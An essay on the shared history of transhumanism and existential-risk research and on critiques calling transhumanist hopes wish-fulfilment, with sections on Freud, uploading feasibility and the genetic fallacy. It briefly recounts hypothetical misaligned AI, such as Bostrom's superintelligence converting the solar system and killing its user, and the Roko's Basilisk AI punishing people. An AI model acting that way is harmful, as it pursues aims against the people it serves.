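# Transhumanist Promises and Warnings of Catastrophe: The Wish-Fulfilment Critique and Its Replies

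## Transhumanism and the study of existential risk: a shared history

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome basic human limits such as ageing, death and limited intelligence. The modern movement took shape in California in the late 1980s. Within about fifteen years, several of its members had also become leading writers on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Often the same people promised that technology might let us live indefinitely and warned that it might kill everyone.

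Critics find it suspicious that the same people make transhumanist promises and warn of catastrophe. They argue that transhumanist futurists, who forecast or advocate long-range technological change, promote fantasies of upgraded brains, digital immortality and robot bodies, and issue warnings partly to look serious. Researchers on existential risk reply that a person's extravagant hopes don't make the dangers they describe any less real. The dispute began before the current wave of AI.

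### The hopes and the fears

The biologist Julian Huxley used the word "transhumanism" in 1957 for the hope that the human species could transcend itself. Max More, a British philosopher who had moved to California, gave the word its present sense in 1990. He defined it as a family of philosophies that seek to carry the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form through science and technology, and he repeats this definition in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) gave a fuller, official definition in *The Transhumanist FAQ*, a handbook on which more than fifty people commented. That definition covers both a movement in favour of using technology to eliminate ageing and greatly enhance human capacities, and the study of the "promises, and potential dangers" of those technologies.

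The promises that critics attack most often include brain enhancement, digital immortality and robot bodies, and Bostrom wrote about all three. For brain enhancement, he suggested brain implants and drugs that sharpen thinking. Digital immortality depends on mind uploading, also called whole brain emulation, which is the proposed transfer or copying of a person's mind into a computer. In the procedure Bostrom described, a detailed scan would record how the brain's roughly 100 billion neurons connect and how strong each connection is. Neuroscientists would supply a working model of each type of neuron, and a powerful computer would then run the whole network, with some link to the outside world or a simulated one. *What is Transhumanism?*, an earlier essay by Bostrom (1998), suggested that people who always kept back-up copies of themselves might enjoy "effectively unlimited life-spans". An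 uploaded mind that wanted to move about in the physical world could control a robot body.

Superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task, is a source of both hope and fear. Bostrom thought it might be the last invention people would ever need to make, because it could then take over scientific and technological work. In the same passage of the FAQ, he wrote that the "paramount question" was how to make its arrival benefit us rather than harm us.

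The 1998 essay, which Bostrom lightly revised in 2001, has the same mixture. It lists ten possibilities that readers could expect to hear about in the coming years. Extinction of intelligent life is the seventh, between vastly extended life spans and the interconnected world of the internet. Other entries include pills that improve one's personality, the settlement of space and the revival of people frozen after death. Bostrom wrote that the risks were "as enormous as the potential benefits", and gave the example of terrorists who obtain advanced nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom) before anyone has a defence against it. He also reported that transhumanists commonly held, as a working assumption, that several of the listed changes or others equally profound would become feasible within about seventy years.

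The warnings seem to have been present from early on. In July 1998, Bostrom (1998) circulated a plan of questions for the handbook in *FAQ*, which already included one on dangers, suggested by a correspondent named Michael Nielsen. Still, only one in ten of the essay's entries is devoted to extinction. In a postscript added in September 2001, Bostrom wrote that his attention had moved towards obstacles and downsides, and that planning to minimise the risks was "a central concern".

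### From the Extropians to Oxford

In 1988 More and a fellow enthusiast, Tom Morrow, published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy*, and in 1992 they founded the Extropy Institute. They coined "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, the natural tendency towards decay. The Extropians' principles included "boundless expansion" and "dynamic optimism", and their politics at first leaned strongly libertarian. Their mailing list probably mattered more than the magazine. Tom Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025) places Bostrom in this community, along with Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist especially interested in uploading, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI.

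Ough also counts the engineer Eric Drexler as an Extropian. Drexler had combined promise and warning before the movement's magazine appeared. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* argued that molecular machines could one day repair human cells and make almost any product cheaply. That same year he co-founded the Foresight Institute to prepare the world for the technology and help introduce it safely.

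Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce, who wants biotechnology to abolish suffering, founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. They hoped for a form of transhumanism that academics could respect, free of the cultishness that some critics had seen in earlier gatherings. Their open wish for respectability matters for the critics' case, but it does not follow that they wrote about extinction to satisfy it.

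Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. It took its original name from the "singularity", a hypothetical point at which self-improving AI transforms the world beyond prediction. According to MIRI's history, the original goal was to accelerate progress towards AI smarter than humans. Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky came to think that such a machine might not share human values, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem. In Ough's telling, Yudkowsky's excitement about AI "had turned to terror". Researchers now call this the alignment problem, and they use "misalignment" for cases where an AI system pursues aims its makers or users did not intend.

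The change may have been less abrupt than that. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the mission on the institute's tax form from 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", so the founders gave at least some thought to safety from the beginning. They also did not drop the wider transhumanist programme at once. From 2006 to 2012 the institute ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference where speakers discussed regenerative medicine and brain-computer interfaces as well as AI. Today the institute calls for a halt to all AI development until someone has solved the alignment problem.

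Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gave the study of catastrophe its central concept. It sorted the ways in which humanity could perish or permanently lose its prospects, and called for systematic work on a subject that he thought scholars had neglected. His announcement on the Foresight Institute's website, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, described the paper as an expanded version of a talk he had given at a Foresight gathering. He tentatively ranked the causes of sudden extinction by probability, putting deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in, a badly programmed superintelligence, and an engineered virus. He illustrated the danger from superintelligence with a machine that, told to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator and kills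 the person who asked.

Several of the hopes of 1998, including uploading, appear in the 2002 paper as hazards. Bostrom imagined a single uploaded mind that improves itself, uses each improvement to find the next, and becomes powerful enough to stop anyone else from uploading. The paper's view of what humanity stands to lose is also openly transhumanist. Bostrom counted it as a disaster if humanity survived but never became "posthuman", his term for beings whose abilities far exceed those of present humans, and critics have disputed that choice ever since.

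The paper that launched research on existential risk came out in a transhumanist journal that its author had co-founded. According to the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies' *Journal History*, Bostrom and Pearce founded the journal in 1998 as *The Journal of Transhumanism*, and the World Transhumanist Association published it until 2004. An innocent explanation is that the journal existed to publish peer-reviewed work on subjects that mainstream journals rejected as too speculative. But anyone who treats the warnings and the promises as unrelated has to explain why they shared an author, a readership and a publisher.

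In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford, where both subjects were studied. The money came from James Martin, a businessman and futurist who believed that the twenty-first century would make or break civilisation. The best insider account is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* by Bostrom's long-time colleague Sandberg (2024), who warns that it is neither complete nor unbiased. For its first few years the institute worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, with funding from a European Union project from 2006 to 2008. A workshop on whole brain emulation in 2007 led to a technical roadmap the next year. In 2008 the institute also held a conference on global catastrophic risks, where Yudkowsky spoke, and Bostrom co-edited a book on the same subject.

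Sandberg's account casts some doubt on the idea that research on catastrophe was the respectable part of the programme. He recalls that the institute was short of money in those years, and that its members felt obliged to write papers other academics would recognise, sometimes on less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". The European grant was for work on enhancement, and catastrophic risk, as Ough notes, was not yet an established academic discipline. Martin's gift, however, is evidence for the idea, since he was interested in the survival of civilisation from the start.

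The enhancement work wound down around 2010. Sandberg explains that its likely effect on the coming years had begun to seem small compared with that of catastrophic risks and AI. Bostrom had started a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. The foundation Open Philanthropy gave the institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and at its peak FHI had about 40 staff. Its relations with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy then deteriorated. The faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

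### The critics

Dale Carrico, a rhetorician with a doctorate from Berkeley, started out close to the movement he attacks. From 2004 to 2008 he was a fellow of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank that Bostrom had co-founded and that took over the transhumanist journal in late 2004. The institute was "technoprogressive", meaning that it wanted technological change to serve democratic and egalitarian ends. In *The Trouble with "Transhumanism"*, an early statement of his doubts published on the institute's website, Carrico (2004) also objected to calling every opponent of a particular technology a luddite. He attacks what he calls superlative futurology, which turns ordinary technical aims into hopes of superintelligence, superlongevity and superabundance. In *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies*, Lincoln Cannon (2009), who defends transhumanism, agrees that such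 exaggeration is nonsensical and harmful but denies that transhumanism depends on it. Carrico thinks that without the exaggeration, nothing would remain of transhumanism except his own politics.

The conservative critics approached the subject differently. The New Atlantis, an American journal of technology and society, started a blog called *Futurisms* in 2009 under Charles T. Rubin, a political scientist, and Ari N. Schulman, a writer and software developer. They promised "civil skepticism" for two reasons. Many of the technical claims seemed to rest more on "wishes and dreams" than on a rigorous assessment of what is possible. More importantly, they thought futurists had a shallow and utopian idea of the human person and of political life, a moral objection that a conservative could hold even if every forecast came true. The two camps of critics read each other, and one contributor to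 The New Atlantis called an attack by Carrico "pretty much spot-on" but advised him to stop calling transhumanists "Robot Cultists".

Later critics, mostly on the left, have written with the AI industry in mind. The best known is the philosopher Émile Torres. Torres (2009), in *Rational Capitulationism*, tentatively endorsed transhumanism, but already observed that the literature on existential risk was "largely due to transhumanist efforts" and that the same intellectuals produced implausibly utopian visions. Speaking to the writer R.U. Sirius in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Torres recalled first criticising transhumanism and then becoming "a sort of transhumanist". Torres later wrote an introduction to existential risks and was a visiting researcher at FHI in 2017, before turning against the field.

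With the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, Torres has since popularised the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, often because so many people could live in it. An article from Case Western Reserve University, *Inamori Center's Émile Torres warns about tech billionaires' ideologies* (2025), summarises Torres's charge that a blend of transhumanism and longtermism drives risky AI ventures. The science writer Adam Becker has made a similar case against the technology industry's visions of the future. Carrico and Torres both knew the movement first-hand, so they are well informed about its culture, but this gives them no special authority on whether a computer could run a mind or whether a superintelligence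 would be dangerous.

These writers have very different politics, but their critique contains two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the promises are wish-fulfilment, meaning that transhumanists believe in uploading or endless life largely because they want these things to be true. The second, called the credibility charge here, is that the warnings are rhetoric that serves to make futurists or their projects look serious, responsible or important. Either claim could be true without the other. Someone who longs for immortality may be wrong about uploading but right that a superintelligent machine would be hard to control, and someone who makes sober forecasts about medicine may exaggerate a danger to win attention.

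## Wish-fulfilment as an explanation of the promises

The idea of wish-fulfilment comes largely from Sigmund Freud, who used it in *The Future of an Illusion* (1927) to explain why people believe in God, a just world order and life after death. Freud thought that small children need a protective father because they are helpless, and that adults need a more powerful one when they discover that they are still helpless. In his view, religious doctrines meet that need, and people believe them because they strongly wish them to be true, even though the evidence is poor.

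In Freud's technical sense, a belief is an illusion if a wish plays a prominent part in producing it, whether or not the belief is true. An error is a false belief that may have nothing to do with what anyone wants, and Freud's example is Aristotle's view that vermin develop out of dung. Columbus was under an illusion when he thought he had found a new sea route to India, because he so clearly wanted to find one. A delusion also grows out of wishes, but it conflicts with reality. Freud gave no example of a delusion, but the clerk's certainty in Gogol's "Diary of a Madman" that he is the King of Spain would be one. An illusion need not conflict with reality. Freud imagined a poor girl who believes that a prince will come for her, and remarked that this has occasionally happened.

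Freud thought the alchemists' hope of turning metals into gold might be an illusion that would come true, since chemists of his day no longer considered it impossible. More counts the alchemists among the forerunners of transhumanism because they searched for an elixir that would cure all disease and grant immortality. So a critic who calls uploading or endless life an illusion in Freud's sense is not claiming that it will never happen. It is a separate question whether a wishful origin counts against a belief at all.

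To support the charge of wish-fulfilment, a critic has to show that transhumanists want these things, that they believe in them, and that they believe because they want them. The desire is easy to show. Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist blogger associated with the Singularity Institute, called Carrico's mocking trio of superlongevity, superintelligence and superabundance a perfect summary of what people want and need.

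An illusion requires a belief as well as a wish, and the belief is harder to identify in transhumanism. More defines transhumanism by its values and goals, and says that no specific prediction is essential to it. But he allows that it depends on a general expectation of continued technological advance, and the movement's official definition affirms that people can fundamentally improve the human condition. Both are beliefs, though vaguer than a predicted date for the first uploaded mind.

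The hard part of the critique is showing that people believe the promises because they want them to be true. One way to test this is to ask whether someone with the same evidence but no stake in the answer would believe them too.

### From healthcare to omnipotence

Carrico set out his explanation most fully in *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (2013), an essay for the philosophy journal *Existenz*. It begins with the everyday futurology of think-tank papers, boardroom presentations and TED talks, which he regards as a form of advertising. He says that a trend is a story that someone tells after the fact, and that a scenario is science fiction without plot or characters. Members of the audience supply what is missing by imagining themselves in it. Advertisements for anti-ageing cream work in much the same way.

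In his view, superlative futurists take this exaggeration much further. Each of their hopes begins with a practical concern and seems plausible partly because it echoes what Jews, Christians and Muslims have long said about God.

| Ordinary concern | Superlative hope | Attribute of God |
|---|---|---|
| Network security and user-friendly software | Superintelligence | Omniscience (knowing everything) |
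| Medical research and access to healthcare | Supercapacitation | Omnipotence (unlimited power) |
| Public welfare | Superabundance | Omnibenevolence (perfect goodness) |

"Supercapacitation" is Carrico's word for a vast increase in a person's powers through enhancement or uploading, and it usually includes superlongevity. Superabundance would come from nanotechnology or nearly free energy, and would spare people the political struggle over who gets what.

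Carrico thinks this kind of futurism draws on terror of death and human limits. He says it promises believers a personal escape and brings their gurus attention and money. He calls the believers "infantile wish-fulfillment fantasists".

Finally, Carrico argues that people who think progress is destiny aren't put off by failed promises. His examples of such promises are nuclear power too cheap to meter, the paperless office, and the leisure that automation was going to bring. For AI, these people appeal to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

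The scheme fits some of its cases better than others. Longer life extends the aims of ordinary medicine, but the link between plenty and perfect goodness is weak, since a rich world could still be a cruel one. The idea of superintelligence also doesn't seem to have grown out of worries about network security. More traces it to a conversation between the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann, which Ulam described in 1958, and to I. J. Good's argument in 1965 that AI would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Computer networks were rare at the time. Carrico may mean only that futurists draw attention away from problems like network security, but that is a complaint about priorities and doesn't explain where the belief came from.

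More also answers the comparison with God. God's attributes are maximums, since nobody can know more than everything. In *Hyperagency as a Core Attraction and Repellant for Transhumanism*, published in the same issue of *Existenz*, More (2013) says that transhumanists want to keep improving themselves and have no final state of perfection in mind. Elsewhere he makes a possible exception for Pearce's goal of eliminating all suffering. This corrects Carrico about what most transhumanists say they want, but it hardly bears on their motive, because a person can long for a life with no fixed limit as intensely as for an eternal one.

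More also denies that transhumanists are terrified of death, on the grounds that death is nothing, simply the end of experience. Yet he calls it extremely undesirable because it ends our ability to create, explore and live. His denial would be a serious objection if Carrico's case depended on terror, but Freud's definition requires only a wish, and More accepts that transhumanists wish to avoid death.

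Transhumanists have a better reply to the charge of inevitability, though not a complete one. The physicist Richard Jones, another critic of the movement, has also accused it of treating technology as destiny. The transhumanist writer Giulio Prisco dismissed the accusation as a straw man, and in *The Marxist and Christian Roots of Transhumanism* (2015) he agreed with a commenter that such determinism is only one strain of transhumanism, if a vocal one. Max More likewise calls progress possible and desirable but not inevitable. Still, he admits that some transhumanists seem attracted to its "iron logic", often in the form of graphs, and Anissimov called the three superlative goals "seemingly inevitable" provided that civilisation kept progressing and avoided disaster. Carrico's criticism therefore applies to some transhumanists, but not to the whole movement.

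### The comparison with religion

Carrico compares transhumanism with religion in order to discredit it. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religious studies, makes a similar comparison mainly to describe it. He coined the name "Apocalyptic AI" for a set of ideas that the roboticist Hans Moravec developed and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made popular. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, summarise it in four parts:

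- The universe divides into mind and body, and likewise into machine and biology, or software and hardware.
- Moravec and others feel alienated in the present world, because biological minds learn slowly and die.
- A glorious new world of computation will put an end to this alienation.
- People will enter that world alongside AIs by uploading their minds into machines.

Geraci took the pattern from Jewish and Christian writings such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation. He also finds their two-stage view of history in Apocalyptic AI, in which technology first produces a paradise on Earth and then replaces biological life altogether, much as Jesus reigns for a thousand years before the old world gives way to the New Jerusalem.

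Carrico compares futurist hopes with the attributes of God, while Geraci compares them with a story about the end of the world. The story fits Moravec and Kurzweil closely, but Geraci built his account around their books, and it may fit other transhumanists less well. Max More, for example, rejects the charge of dualism. He says most transhumanists are functionalists, who define a mental state by how it responds to the senses, interacts with other mental states and produces behaviour. On that view, something other than neurons could carry a mind, but it would have to be something physical. This is a good answer to the charge that uploaders believe in an immaterial soul, but it doesn't show that they value the body as much as the mind.

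The anthropologist Beth Singler studied such groups first-hand. At a two-day transhumanist conference at a British university, she heard one speaker tell an audience of about 60 that there was a strong ethical duty to eliminate suffering in all sentient beings. When she suggested that the group's search for the ultimate ground of goodness sounded rather like talk about a deity, the members strongly denied it.

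She also followed LessWrong, the online forum Yudkowsky founded, and its reaction to a thought experiment called Roko's Basilisk. In 2010 a member argued that a future superintelligence, acting for the greater good, would have to punish everyone who had known it might exist but had not helped create it. Yudkowsky banned the topic and said the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers. Other members compared the superintelligence to the punishing God they had heard about in Sunday school.

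According to Geraci and Robinson, Singler argues that anxiety underlies both the hopes and the fears. If she is right, wish-fulfilment cannot be the whole explanation. Presumably nobody wants the Basilisk to exist, yet some people seem to have taken it seriously enough to suffer. A community that can believe something horrible on such weak grounds may believe something pleasant for the same reasons, such as being too easily persuaded by long, clever arguments. But Singler observed only two groups, and observing people's behaviour can't establish what caused their beliefs.

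Transhumanists disagree about how much of the comparison with religion to accept. More has said since 1990 that transhumanism can serve some of the functions of a religion without faith, the supernatural or a higher power. He also cites a 2005 pilot study in which people with strong religious views tended to reject transhumanist ideas and to see them as competition. That finding does little to settle the disagreement, because Geraci and Robinson also expect conflict between religion and transhumanism, and explain it as competition for the same religious territory. Cannon welcomes the comparison. He thinks myth and a religious attitude can move people who would otherwise do nothing, and he would bet on something like transhumanism or Mormonism outlasting any ideology of "eloquent moderation", by which he means Carrico's.

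A resemblance to religion is weak evidence of wish-fulfilment. Jesus heals the sick and feeds the hungry in the Gospels, and doctors and farmers now do both routinely. We don't call vaccination an illusion just because it achieves what people used to pray for. The resemblance suggests that the wish is old and very common, but it doesn't show whether a particular believer also has good reasons.

### Carrico's dilemma

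Carrico has another argument that works without any comparison to religion. He made it in a blog post of 2009, in reply to Anissimov's embrace of the three superlative goals, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. Either transhumanist goals restate, in very general terms, what people already want from medicine, software and manufacturing, or they depart from it.
2. If they restate it, almost everyone agrees with them already and nobody needs a movement to affirm them.
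3. If they depart from it, they have nothing to do with actual science.
4. Therefore transhumanism is either superfluous or unscientific.

Carrico argues that people join the transhumanist subculture because they enjoy belonging. When someone announces a plan to live for thousands of years, he says, the announcement signals membership and has no other definite effect on what the person does. If he is right, the superlative goals look much more like daydreams than goals.

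Cannon's point about motivation is a reply to the second premise. Almost everyone wants less disease, but few people devote their lives to reducing it, and a movement might motivate more of them to act. This is reasonable, but Cannon offers no evidence that transhumanists have achieved more than other people who share their general aims.

The third premise is the weak one. A goal can be far more ambitious than current research and still depend on research to achieve it. It can also change which research people choose to do. Much of medicine, for example, deals with cancer, heart disease and dementia one at a time. Someone who wants to abolish ageing has a reason to look instead for the changes in older bodies that make all of these diseases more likely. Both kinds of researcher could use the same laboratory methods and standards of evidence, but they would spend a budget differently.

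Anissimov made a similar argument in the comments under Carrico's post. He claimed that most gerontologists saw ageing as a mystical, unstoppable force, and argued that attacking its biochemical foundations could bring substantial benefits even if it never led to an indefinite lifespan. Carrico called the claim about gerontologists "utter nonsense" and replied that medical researchers solve actual problems as they can. He may well have been right to reject the claim, since Anissimov gave no evidence for it. But the argument about priorities doesn't depend on that claim, only on funds being limited and goals having some influence on how people spend them.

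Some of Carrico's own remarks also count against the third premise. He did not doubt that many biochemists and gerontologists would admit a fond debt to the popular writings of Drexler and Aubrey de Grey, a British campaigner against ageing, much as ancient historians might admit one to *Ben Hur*. He also complained that loose talk about Drexler's nanotechnology had made it almost impossible to discuss the funding and regulation of real nanoscale research. If either remark is true, extreme goals do affect science, though it remains to be settled whether the effect is good.

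In *Your mind will not be uploaded*, Jones worries that talk of uploading distorts scientific priorities. Neuroscientists who simulate brains on computers can benefit if Kurzweil promises immortality to a wide readership, even if they don't promise it themselves, and the money might do more good in experimental work on the causes of dementia. The essay underlies the main chapter on uploading in *Against Transhumanism*, a short e-book of Jones's essays on the subject. Even Prisco (2016), in *Review of 'Against Transhumanism' by Richard Jones*, treated him as an opponent who understood the movement, remarking that outspoken critics of transhumanism often see it very clearly.

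A reader with four neurological disorders objected that healthy people find it too easy to dismiss the hope of a different body or mind. Jones replied that distant dreams should not divert effort from work that could help people within their lifetimes. He gives no figures for how much money has been diverted, so his worry is plausible but unproven.

Anissimov and Jones both argue about what research would yield if it fell short of its extreme goal, which seems to depend on the goal. Treatments that slowed ageing slightly would be worth having. A partial upload would be worth nothing to the person who hoped to survive by it, although the attempt might teach scientists a lot about the brain. Jones is pessimistic about ageing too. He points out that life expectancy has risen mostly because fewer people die early, and that diseases such as Alzheimer's seem as hard to treat as ever. But a biologist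 could share his pessimism about thousand-year lives and still think it sensible to study ageing itself.

### Scientific language and scientific objections

Carrico argued in the same 2009 post that futurists use scientific language to give their fantasies a "reality-effect", meaning the air of reality that people now grant scientific statements. (The critic Roland Barthes had used the phrase for the incidental details that make a novel seem true to life.) Adding neuron counts and processor speeds to a plea to escape death makes it sound like a forecast rather than a prayer, and believers who repeat it to one another can come to feel that the future has already begun. Carrico objects to presenting faith as science, though not to faith as such, and he enjoys science fiction.

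This may describe how some readers respond to futurist writing, but serious technical proposals also contain numbers that others can check. An engineer's drawings make an unbuilt bridge seem real and let other engineers work out whether it would stand. So we can conclude little from scientific language until someone checks the science.

Carrico's own objection to uploading is conceptual. In another blog post, *miniscule probabilities* (2008), he called it impossible rather than merely very improbable. He wrote that consciousness is a process in a living body and depends on the material that carries it, and that life is finite, vulnerable and no perpetual motion machine. He asserts this more than he argues for it. Functionalists deny the claim about consciousness, and More suggests that a mind might survive if synthetic parts that worked equally well gradually replaced its neurons. A very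 long life wouldn't require perpetual motion, because living things take in energy from outside.

Jones gives readers much more to check. He counts a mind as uploaded if a computer simulation of the brain produces outputs indistinguishable from the brain's own. He concludes that this almost certainly could not happen to anyone now alive.

The first difficulty Jones raises is mapping the brain's connections. A human brain contains about 100,000 miles of fibres called axons and at least a hundred trillion connections. When Jones wrote, biologists had mapped the whole nervous system of just one animal, a worm with about 300 neurons. The finest fibres show up only under an electron microscope, which requires thin slices of tissue. Magnetic resonance scanners can image an intact brain, but only at a scale of millimetres. Jones expects scientists to map a human brain eventually, perhaps within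 decades, but only a dead one. That map would leave out the living brain's electrical and chemical state and the properties of each connection, which vary and change as a person learns.

The deeper difficulty is the level of detail a simulation would need. Engineers can simulate the chip in a mobile phone without tracking its electrons, because they designed the circuits so that small physical differences don't disturb the ones and zeros. Jones sees no reason to expect such a digital layer in the brain, which nobody designed. In nerve cells, protein molecules change shape in response to their surroundings. These changes let electrical signals pass, release chemical messengers and strengthen or weaken connections. Jones concludes that the basic unit of information processing in living things is the molecule, not the neuron. A true simulation would therefore have to work at the molecular scale,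 which would take far more computing power than he could foresee.

This is a strong case against uploading anyone soon, but a weaker one against ever doing it. Evolution can produce something close to a digital system, such as the four-letter code of DNA, and most of the molecular detail in neurons may average out and make no difference to thought. Jones is much less certain about the distant future than about the next few decades. Unlike Carrico, he is willing to call the brain a computer, though one very different from ours, and he sees no need for new physics to explain it. He suggests, "very tentatively", that quantum randomness in the forces between molecules might make uploading impossible in principle. A reader replied that this showed at most that a mind needs a particular kind of physical substrate.

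Jones also blames the belief in early uploading on metaphors that people take too literally, excessive optimism about the pace of technology, confusion between evolved and designed systems, and "above all wishful thinking" that comes from an aversion to death. In Freud's terms, some of these causes produce error, not illusion. Someone who has often heard that the brain is "hard-wired" could overrate the prospects for uploading without wanting to live in a computer. Jones doesn't explain how he knows that the wish matters most. But he argues that the belief is mistaken before he explains why people hold it, so his scientific objections would stand even if he were wrong about their motives.

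Some transhumanists accept much of Jones's timetable. Prisco, commenting on the post that announced Jones's e-book, *Transhumanism*, wrote that the most visionary technologies might eventually come true but agreed that they were not imminent. Fear of one's own death explains this kind of belief less well, since uploading would save nobody alive today if it arrived centuries from now. Cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, might preserve people until then. Jones accepts that a brain could stay unchanged indefinitely at a low enough temperature, but he doubts that it would reach that temperature intact, because death and freezing both disturb the molecules that matter.

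Jones later returned to Kurzweil's forecasts in *The slow road to digital matter*, twenty years after *The Singularity Is Near* was published. In 2005 Kurzweil expected Drexler's kind of nanotechnology by about 2025 and superhuman AI in 2029. The nanotechnology remains largely unrealised. Jones thinks Drexler took too much from mechanical engineering, whereas inside a cell everything jiggles constantly, surfaces stick together and water behaves like a thick fluid. The nearest thing to medical nanobots so far is the delivery system in the messenger RNA vaccines against Covid, which copies the methods of biology.

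AI has advanced much more than nanotechnology. In 2013 Carrico thought that Moore's law was no more likely to produce a superintelligent AI any time soon than a growing pile of sand or abacuses. Jones, who has no sympathy for the movement, now writes that nobody can doubt the "huge progress" in the field. Kurzweil hoped for both technologies, so nobody could have told from his hopes which would advance.

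## What a motive can show about the truth of a belief

Suppose Jones is right that people believe in imminent uploading mostly because they don't want to die. Students of logic learn that this wouldn't make uploading any less likely. They learn that judging a claim by where it came from is called the genetic fallacy, a name the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel used in a 1934 book.

The philosopher of science Maarten Boudry gives a real example in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021), an article for the blog of the American Philosophical Association. Nazi Germany was the first country to pass a public smoking ban, and German scientists were among the first to establish that smoking causes cancer. When Western countries considered bans much later, the tobacco industry asked whether they really wanted to follow the Nazis. The question was irrelevant, because the evidence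 that smoking is harmful is overwhelming.

Yudkowsky's essay *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008) cites a stock example closer to transhumanism, the argument that the Wright brothers must be liars because flight is a religious idea. Carrico's comparison between futurist hopes and the attributes of God would be an equally bad argument if he offered it as proof that the hopes are false.

### Bulverism

In 1941 the novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis coined the word "Bulverism" for a closely related habit. He imagined a boy called Ezekiel Bulver, who heard his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Bulver's mother replied, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver decided that he would never need to refute his opponents, because he could assume they were wrong and explain how they had become so silly.

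Lewis's example was his bank balance. Suppose he has done his accounts and believes he has plenty of money, and you suspect wishful thinking. You will learn nothing about the balance by studying his state of mind, so you have to work through the sum yourself. If the arithmetic turns out to be wrong, and only then, a concealed wish may help to explain the mistake.

Jones follows this order in his case against uploading, but Carrico often reverses it. Reversing it is a fault in how Carrico argues, though his diagnosis could still be correct.

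A commenter on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes Lewis's remark that all beliefs have causes, and that a reason is a special kind of cause. Roger White gives an example in *You just believe that because* (2010). He believes that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory both causes and justifies the belief. So when we trace a belief back to its causes, we may or may not find a good reason among them.

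### When origins matter

Lewis's advice works well for sums we can do ourselves. But few people can judge whether a brain simulation would need to track individual molecules, so most of us have to rely on someone's word. Nathan Ballantyne points out in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015) that we can't accept everything we hear, and that checking all of it would overwhelm us. We cope partly by deciding which sources are biased.

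Yudkowsky's essay *The Genetic Fallacy* suggests that the causes of a belief determine how reliable it is, and gives a good example of trust based on origins. We can't evaluate the millions of positions behind a move that the chess computer Deep Blue recommends, but we trust the move because we know how the program searches.

Philosophers call an argument that a belief is unjustified because of how people came to hold it a debunking argument. Guy Kahane sets out the usual form in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011):

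1. Some process explains why a person holds a belief.
2. That process is "off track", meaning that it does not follow the truth.
3. Therefore the person's belief is unjustified.

A critic who accuses transhumanists of wish-fulfilment has to show that their beliefs are off track, meaning that transhumanists would hold them whether or not they were true. Beliefs chosen by tossing a coin are off track in this way, and so are those of a doting mother who would admire anything her son did.

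That is harder than it sounds, because the off-track process must exclude any better one. Kahane discusses a medical theory that Karl Marx wrote about alienation because he had an agonising skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if the theory is true, the disease may only have drawn Marx's attention to something he had independent reason to believe. Or it may have led him to look for reasons, and he may have kept the belief because he found good ones. Kahane distinguishes this from rationalisation, where the influence also distorts the search. Similarly, dread of death might lead a student to study neuroscience without determining what she later concludes about uploading.

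Kahane also argues that a successful debunking can show that someone has no good reason to believe a claim, but not that the claim is false. There may be an equally damaging explanation of why other people deny the claim.

Justin McBrayer goes further in *The Epistemology of Genealogies* (2018) and writes that "there's no such thing as a genetic fallacy". If 90% of the marbles in an urn are white and you draw one, you have good reason to think it is white before you look. Similarly, if you learn that a belief came from a source that is usually right, you have a reason to think it is true.

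McBrayer explains the possible results with a car's fuel gauge that reads "full". If a friend tests the gauge and finds it accurate, you can be more confident that you have petrol. If the friend finds a cut wire, you lose your reason for thinking the tank is full but gain no reason to think it empty. If the friend finds that the factory installed the float wrongly, so that the gauge reads "full" when the tank is empty, you should conclude that you are probably about to run out. McBrayer disagrees with Kahane about this last case, in which the origin of the belief is evidence that it is false.

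Wishing for something seems to be no evidence for or against the belief that it will happen. Wanting to live for a thousand years has no obvious connection with whether biologists will find a way to do it. A critic might reply that the wish is evidence against the belief, because every earlier hope of escaping death has failed. But that record is a reason to consider the claim unlikely before looking at anyone's motives, and it counts equally against someone who expects immortality and dreads it.

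Some beliefs are supported by evidence that doesn't depend on how they arose. The chemist August Kekulé is supposed to have got the idea that benzene is a ring from a dream of a snake eating its own tail. He later confirmed the idea by experiment, so it would have been silly to object to his results because of the dream. Boudry accepts that origins don't matter in such cases, but only where the independent evidence is very strong. He compares religious belief with the belief that spirits move the cup on a Ouija board. Once psychologists had shown that the participants push the cup themselves with tiny movements they don't notice, there was little reason left to believe in the spirits, although nobody had strictly disproved them.

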